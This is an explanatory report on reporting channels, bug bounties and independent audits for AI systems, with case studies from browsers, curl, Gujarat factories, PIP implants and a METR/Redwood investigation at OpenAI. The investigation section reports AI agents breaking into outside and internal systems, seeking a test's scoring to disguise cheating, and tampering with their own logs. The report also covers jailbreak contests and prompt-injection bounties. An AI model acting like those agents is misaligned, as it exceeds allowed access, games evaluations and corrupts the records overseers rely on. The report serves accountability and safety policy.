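Developers also complain about reports that they can't use. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, accepted reports of them, and only one of the seven that mentioned false statements by the model accepted reports of those. Companies said that such problems had no clear security impact, couldn't be reproduced or couldn't be fixed. Google wrote in its policy that preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

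A security team can't investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot. But drug companies still have to collect reports of side effects and warn people, even though they can't remove most side effects. An AI flaw that nobody can fix may likewise be a reason to warn users or keep the product away from children.

The volume of reports is also a problem. Experts told the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. Some suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. Asking for the exact model version, the prompts, and the number of attempts and failures would also help, because developers could then rerun the test automatically. This works only if they keep the old version, which is one more reason for them to stop replacing models without notice.

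## Bug bounties for AI systems

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of defined kinds of flaw. A company that gets too many vague or repetitive reports can use a bounty to reward good ones. Netscape offered the first recognisable bug bounty in 1995, for an early version of its web browser, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

### From report to payment

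The terms that Anthropic had in force in May 2026 for its public security bounty are fairly typical:

1. Anthropic publishes the scope, which is the list of flaws it will pay for. The bounty covers faults in its code and infrastructure. It excludes what the Claude models write, including jailbreaks and false statements.
2. A searcher finds a fault and sends a report with steps that reproduce it and a working demonstration.
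3. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days. Its staff then triage it, which means they check whether the fault is real, new and in scope, and how serious it is.
4. The staff follow the searcher's steps. If these don't reproduce the fault, there is no reward.
5. Anthropic pays the first person who reported the fault. Several faults with the same underlying cause earn one payment.
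6. Engineers repair the fault, and the searcher can publish it once Anthropic has agreed to the timing in writing.

Searchers may also tell other companies about similar flaws in their products, which is useful when several products share one weakness.

### What a search is worth

Before starting, a searcher can estimate the expected gain:

gain = v × f × R − C

Here v is the chance of finding a valid flaw that is in scope, f is the chance that nobody has already reported it, R is the reward and C is the cost of the search. If the search takes 40 hours and the searcher values an hour at $30, C is $1,200. With v at 40%, f at 80% and R at $5,000, the expected payment is $1,600 and the expected gain is $400.

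If more people search and f falls to 50%, the expected payment drops to $1,000 and the search loses $200. Searchers have to guess f because they can't see what the company already knows. But in one case, while working on a broad fix for a type of fault in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic warned that it would probably close new reports of that type as duplicates.

A narrow scope has the same effect. If f stays at 80% but half of the flaws the searcher might find are out of scope, v falls to 20% and the search loses $400. The reward would have to be $7,500 for the searcher to break even. A sensible searcher would work on something else, and the company might take the lack of reports as a sign that its product is safe.

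Figures for searchers' effort are rare, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports some for two contests to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody won the $15,000 prize. The second tested a newer version of the safeguards for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four entries got the model to answer all the questions and won a total of $55,000, although Anthropic judged only one clearly universal.

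That is about $15 an hour on average, but nearly everyone got nothing. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so some people evidently took part for fun or for their reputation, motives the formula leaves out.

### What bounties find in ordinary software

Web browsers provide the best evidence on cost. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. For comparison, the table also includes the seven-year bounty program for curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products contain. The curl figures come from AISLE, which sells AI security tools.

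| Software | Total paid | Flaws rewarded | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | About $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 |
| Firefox | About $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| curl | Over $90,000 | 81 | $1,100 |

Finifter and colleagues concluded that both browser bounties compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. Chrome's cost about $190,000 a year and found 167 flaws a year, which one employee would have struggled to match. But these costs leave out the staff who read the reports, including the invalid ones. Bounties also accounted for only 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome's security notices listed as fixed, and 24% of Firefox's. Most of the rest must have come from the makers' staff or unpaid outsiders.

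Just over half of the people who hunt for bugs on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, are aged 18 to 24, according to IT Brew. They may be very good at breaking software, but few will have treated a patient who became dependent on a chatbot.

### What AI companies pay for

Bounties for flaws in the behaviour of AI models are recent. Anthropic announced one in August 2024 that accepted only repeatable flaws that could produce a variety of bad outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found no bounty of this kind at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

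| Programme | Main targets | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Agents that attackers can hijack or that do harm, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | Public | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
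| Anthropic security | Faults in code and infrastructure | Public, except people under US sanctions | Not in the general terms |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on weapons topics | Invited applicants | $25,000 in 2025 |
| Google AI | Attacks that change a victim's account or steal data | Public | $20,000 |

OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March 2026 for problems that aren't ordinary security vulnerabilities. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) says the program pays when text from an attacker can take over a user's agent at least half the time and make it leak data or do something harmful. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information don't qualify. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*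 quotes the company as saying it can't reward "requests for general product improvements".

The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it's too strict for this kind of attack. An attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 agents if someone tried it on 1,000. A threshold based on expected harm would be better, because a severe flaw could then qualify at a much lower success rate. The searcher would then need to report every attempt, including the failures.

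In July 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Even the higher reward may be low for the work involved. Anthropic's second contest took about 3,700 combined hours to produce one clear universal jailbreak, which would be worth $111,000 in labour at $30 an hour. However, the two companies' safeguards differ, and an expert would probably need far less time than the average contestant.

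Anthropic's invitation-only bounty offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that limiting the number of participants let the company give timely feedback. Anthropic replaced the programme with a similar one in May 2025. In mid-2026 it began accepting reports of jailbreaks that get its model Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, although its announcements don't mention a reward.

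Google pays according to both the product and the flaw. SecurityWeek reports that an attack that modifies a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an earlier set of terms, excluded jailbreaks and false answers in a user's own session, and sent people to a separate reporting channel.

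Some outsiders pay for reports of flaws that the makers' own bounties exclude. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety rules and covers various models and apps. A buyer that doesn't sell the model has less reason to dismiss an embarrassing flaw as trivial, but it can't fix the flaw.

### Five past hazards

The terms of OpenAI's safety bounty are a reasonable test of how today's bounties would have handled past hazards. According to ITPro, an attacker must be able to abuse the issue to cause material harm, the searcher must be able to reproduce it consistently, and it must have a clear fix. Suppose each maker below had offered a bounty for its own product on those terms.

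| Hazard | Could one person reproduce it? | Did the maker already know? | Would the bounty have paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Volkswagen's defeat device | Yes, with equipment | Yes | No |
| False shortfalls in Horizon | Sometimes | Fujitsu had logged many faults | Probably not |
| Valve damage from fen-phen | No | Apparently not | No |

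The Copilot leak, which an outsider could trigger by email, is close to the first item on OpenAI's list.

Anyone could get GPT-4o to praise a terrible idea, and restoring the old version was a clear fix. But the problem involved no attacker, and OpenAI might have treated a request for a less flattering chatbot as a general product improvement. The case-by-case clause could perhaps have covered GPT-4o congratulating someone who had stopped taking medication. Even then, thousands of people noticed the problem within days, and a bounty pays only the first person to report it.

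Anyone who could afford to measure a car's exhaust on the road could easily reproduce the effect of Volkswagen's device. But the company already knew about the device and spent over a year giving regulators innocent explanations for the emissions, so it would hardly have paid an outsider for the true explanation. If the researchers had accepted terms like Anthropic's, they would also have needed Volkswagen's agreement before publishing. That clause protects customers while an honest company repairs a flaw, but it would have helped Volkswagen hide the device.

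The harm from Horizon came from ordinary use. A subpostmaster who kept pressing Enter on a frozen screen wasn't attacking the system, so OpenAI's terms would not have covered the fault. A company also has to admit that a flaw exists before it can pay someone for finding it, and the Post Office denied for years that Horizon could be to blame.

Nobody could have demonstrated the damage from fen-phen on demand, because the evidence was a pattern across patients. A company could also pay for statistical evidence of harm, but people looking for such evidence about a chatbot would need its usage logs.

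These five hazards were chosen for variety, so one clear payment among them isn't an estimate of the share bounties would catch in general. It does show that bounties work when one person can demonstrate the flaw and the maker wants to know about it. Rewards to whistleblowers make more sense for hazards that a maker is hiding, because the maker doesn't decide whether to pay.

### AI-written reports

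AI has made reports cheap to write. Suppose an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and a valid one earns $500. Sending it is profitable if the chance that it's valid is above 1 in 500. If each report takes an hour to check, the company could spend nearly 500 hours checking reports for each real flaw it finds.

Something like this happened to curl. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told LWN, a news site for free software, how he had tried to stop the invalid reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough.

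The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. It said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Then the reports got much better, a change that Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) dates to around March. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), from April, says reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate even though curl no longer paid for them. About 15 to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. Almost every report now involved AI.

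Ending the payments presumably deterred some people from sending junk reports. But AI tools were improving in the same months, and curl had also changed its reporting platform, so its experience can't show how much the money mattered. Curl is also famous, so finding a flaw in it looks good on a CV. An obscure product may get few reports without a reward.

AI was finding real flaws in curl before the bounty closed. AISLE says its system found five vulnerabilities that received official identification numbers, and it got credit for 24 other code changes. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg by then knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

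Larger companies have instead kept paying for reports and tried to filter them. The code-hosting service GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that are theoretical or false. OpenAI multiplies the reward for high-quality reports.

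A refundable deposit is another option. With a $20 deposit that the sender loses if the report is invalid, the $1 report above would be worth sending only if its chance of being valid were over 4%. However, a deposit would also discourage beginners and people in poor countries, and a company could keep the money by rejecting valid reports.

A company can partly automate triage if it has defined success in advance. In its second jailbreak contest, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful. It later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of the results. That figure is low partly because the grader only had to judge answers to eight fixed questions. A bounty of this kind tests a particular safeguard well, but it's unlikely to reveal a hazard that nobody thought to ask about.

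### Will AI replace the searchers?

SecurityWeek's *Will AI Kill the Bug Bounty Industry?* describes a future in which finding flaws is no longer the hard part. If a company's own models can search its code cheaply, it seems to have little reason to pay outsiders. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues, however, that the most damaging vulnerabilities are rarely single, obvious flaws, and that finding them takes creativity and many lines of attack. Dave Gerry, who runs Bugcrowd, told IT Brew that AI lets bounty hunters search at a scale and speed never seen before. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible because outsiders can use AI too.

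OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence than either side's predictions. Its engineers already use its models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes. Yet *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its security rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. That month OpenAI also announced that it was bringing in researchers from the security company Cathedral to attack its systems. It evidently expects outsiders to find things that its own staff and models miss. The remaining flaws may also be harder to find, which would raise C in the searcher's calculation and call for larger rewards.

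### Who judges a report

A harder objection is that the maker decides what counts as a flaw. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic answered that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may well be right, but it also cited its own review of recent usage, which outsiders couldn't check.

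Another report about Fable 5 had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic improved the safeguard anyway, which meant blocking more harmless requests.

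Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores, so a jailbreak's level could fall to 0 as existing tools improve.

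A shared scale would make disputes easier to settle, because both sides would have to say which score they disagreed about. But a company that does the scoring can still mark down a finding that embarrasses it. An outside panel could decide disputed cases, especially when the reward or the right to publish depends on the score.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a bounty works. A non-disclosure agreement is reasonable for biological jailbreaks, since the details could help someone build a weapon. But the number of participants, hours, valid reports and rewards, and the average repair time, wouldn't help anyone do that. Anthropic published most of these figures for its two contests in 2025, whereas OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounties don't promise to publish any results. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a bounty pays nobody because the product is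 safe or because too few people are searching.

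## Independent audits of AI systems

In an independent audit, a party that neither built nor runs the system examines it against a stated standard or question. Unlike a bug bounty, where the company decides which flaws count, an audit can take that decision away from the company, but only if its terms allow it.

### Three jobs with one name

People use the word "audit" for at least three jobs. A compliance check compares a company with a written standard. An open-ended search looks for hazards nobody has identified yet. An incident investigation works out what happened in a known event.

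| | Compliance check | Open-ended search | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Whoever wrote the standard | The searchers, within limits the company usually sets | Whoever commissions it |
| Who usually pays | The company | The company, a government or a charity | The company, a government or the investigators' own funders |
| What the examiners see | The records and samples the standard names | The product, sometimes with deeper access | Records of the event, and staff |
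| Who may publish | Often only the certificate is public | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract or the law |
| Example | TÜV Rheinland at the implant maker PIP | Cathedral's attacks on OpenAI's systems | METR at OpenAI |

A company with a dangerous product can pass a compliance check if the standard doesn't cover the danger. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had an automatic review system would have passed the company, even though the system wasn't running in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

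A search could find that sort of gap, but finding nothing is hard to interpret because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. Incident investigations have a clearer question to answer, but they start only after something has gone wrong. Whoever commissions one can also narrow or stop it, as when the Post Office ended Second Sight's work on Horizon.

### The Gujarat experiment

Financial auditors revealed only 11% of the corporate frauds that companies had not disclosed themselves. One possible reason is that an auditor who finds too much may lose the client. The best test of that idea comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

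Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

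Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around two cities. They randomly put 233 of the plants under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
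3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, with many of the false figures just under it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

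Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. If nobody had punished violations, better audits might have changed little.

A simple calculation shows how the parts work together. Let G be what an auditor gains from a false report, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. Lying pays when

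G > q × L

Random assignment lowers G, because a plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Rechecks raise q. If an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that the engineers will remeasure at least one. Better pay raises L, because the auditor has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together, so it is unknown how well any one would work alone. They suspect that higher pay without rechecks would do little, because plants could still bribe the auditors.

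This is easiest to apply to AI in compliance checks. Two engineers who measure the same outlet should get similar answers, but two teams searching a model for unknown hazards may find quite different things. One substitute would be to plant known faults in a test copy of the model and count how many the auditors find. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it.

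Suppose an auditor finds six of ten planted faults, and real faults are about as hard to find. If the chance of a serious fault was 20% before the audit, a clean report lowers it to about 9%, since (0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09. The clean report is useful evidence, but the remaining risk is high enough to justify looking further.

### PIP breast implants

In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. PIP had a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a private German company that certified medical devices under EU law as a "notified body". PIP had chosen TÜV as its certifier.

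TÜV's mandate was mostly about procedures. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), its job was to verify how PIP operated, not to test the finished implants. PIP showed TÜV's auditors extensive paperwork about the declared gel and hid everything about the other gel. The EU's highest court largely agreed about the mandate. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but it had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules.

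The ruling set out what TÜV had to do and didn't forbid it from doing more. But a certifier chosen by the manufacturer has little reason to do checks that nobody requires, especially if a competitor would skip them.

A fairly simple comparison of purchase and production records might have exposed the fraud. In February 2021 a French appeal court held that TÜV should have noticed that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). But TÜV had no general duty to read such business records.

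Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was at fault. A German appeal court thought regular, announced inspections were enough when nothing looked suspicious, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. The 2021 French ruling awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, but in May 2023 France's highest court quashed all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the dispute to Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that in 2024 the same court held that TÜV could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up warning signs. The criminal courts treated TÜV as one of PIP's victims.

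ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020), a review by the French regulator, attributes the alarm to a rise in reports of ruptured implants, a surgeon's warnings and a denunciation of the company. The surgeon had written to the agency repeatedly without getting a reply. Under the coding rule, the first alert belongs to the surgeon or to whoever made the denunciation.

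The French regulator doubted that even a surprise inspection would have uncovered the fraud at PIP, because the fraud was so elaborate. The regulator had not inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010, so it had some interest in believing this. It was more hopeful about inspections in its recommendations, which called for inspectors to routinely compare raw materials with finished products and to check what companies paid for the materials, since a low price can reveal a substitute.

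### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The fullest public example of an outside investigation at an AI company followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

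| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days on site over three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI. Nearly all the data was from 7 July onwards |
| Questions | Seven. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh |
| Data | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
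| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits for the analysis |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The seventh question was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question is reasonable, though a yes would also suit OpenAI. OpenAI had a broad right to redact, but it and METR tried to agree on wording that showed where material had been removed. METR could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to METR's conclusions, and it said OpenAI had not. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

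OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would make almost every agent look like an attacker. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set. They tested its completeness by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had refused to provide more transcripts, the investigators could have complained in their report but could not have forced it to.

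### What the investigators added and what they missed

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Forlini put it at 37 pages, against 91 for the outside report. OpenAI's report covered the whole episode, while the outside report went much deeper into how the agents worked together and why. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and mostly wanted to learn how it was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. News stories had often described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. METR and Redwood also found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained false records, which agents had created while experimenting with ways to tamper with their own logs.

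The false records matter for any audit that depends on logs. They were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that an agent had hidden its actions more successfully.

The two reports don't fully corroborate each other. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work for its own account, and the outsiders neither saw that account in advance nor had the job of checking it. They also could not:

- run the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI had locked away
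- search OpenAI's systems directly, although they could ask for more data
- examine the agents' earlier unauthorised communication during training, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure
- judge OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans for preventing another incident

The most serious limitation is that the investigators had no mandate to ask why OpenAI's early alerts didn't stop the tests. The report provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour but very little about the company's.

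The investigators also had little time. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They said these agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

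METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that auditors can have even if they refuse payment. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this concern affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

### The European Commission's powers

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's invitation. The office can do this either to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

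*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is a sensible precaution after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, since a company that can't see the evaluators' questions will find it harder to prepare a model for them.

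When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

The independence test could be awkward to apply because the people who know most about examining advanced models have often worked with the companies that make them. METR's agreement with OpenAI might count against it, even though METR took no fee. The rule tells the Commission to weigh such ties but doesn't ban them, so a lot depends on how strict the Commission is.

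These powers haven't yet produced a public result. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026, after both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission could have excellent access to released models but little authority over the unreleased ones that caused the break-ins.

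### American proposals

US states have moved towards outside audits and then drawn back. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The final law only requires them to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This defence would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It could also have weakened lawsuits, which have sometimes exposed hazards that certifiers missed.

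Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft federal bill that Anthropic has been circulating and that leaked in October 2026. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their most powerful models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

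The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress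 should act on".

The suspension of Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak is an argument for a high standard. But it is hard to show that a hazard is "imminent" when nobody has measured it well, and Anthropic would benefit from the limit it proposes.

The payment rule also does not reflect the main lesson from Gujarat. Even if a developer pays the same fee for a favorable report and an unfavorable one, a lenient evaluator can expect more work when the developer is free to choose a different evaluator next year. The 72-hour rule can allow long delays too. If an assessment takes two months and the evaluator finds a serious danger in the first week, the deadline for reporting it is still at least seven weeks away.

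### Licensed auditors, government inspectors and volunteers

Licensed private auditors could supply more skilled people than most governments can hire, and the threat of losing a licence should discourage careless work. But licensing alone did little to prevent false reports in Gujarat, where the auditors who filed them were all certified. The case is stronger for licensed auditors whom a regulator assigns and rechecks, with a levy on developers paying for the audits and rechecks. This suits compliance checks best, since two auditors can compare their answers. But there are only a few AI developers and a few capable evaluators, so random assignment would be less anonymous than it was among hundreds of factories, and evaluators would soon be assigned the same developer again.

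Government inspectors are the obvious choice for investigating an incident when the company's own conduct is in question, because they don't depend on the developer for their next contract and can demand records and act on what they find. But they can still fail. Gujarat's high court introduced private auditors because people thought state inspections weren't working. French inspectors visited PIP in June 2001, found several major problems and accepted the company's promises to fix them. That August, their agency planned to suspend the implants over a disinfectant that PIP used, but dropped the plan after concluding that the process matched what PIP had declared for its certificate. According to ANSM's *Situation update on checking procedures* (2020), TÜV had endorsed that conclusion. Inspectors who rely on a private certifier in this way add little independent evidence.

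Voluntary arrangements are fast. METR's team reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company linked its agents to the break-in, and was in the building that evening. The report came out four weeks later, whereas the Commission was still reading replies in December. A company may also show a trusted auditor raw material that it would fight to keep from a regulator. But it can also refuse an audit or agree only to the questions it likes. Auditors also need staff to speak frankly, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made staff less willing to do so.
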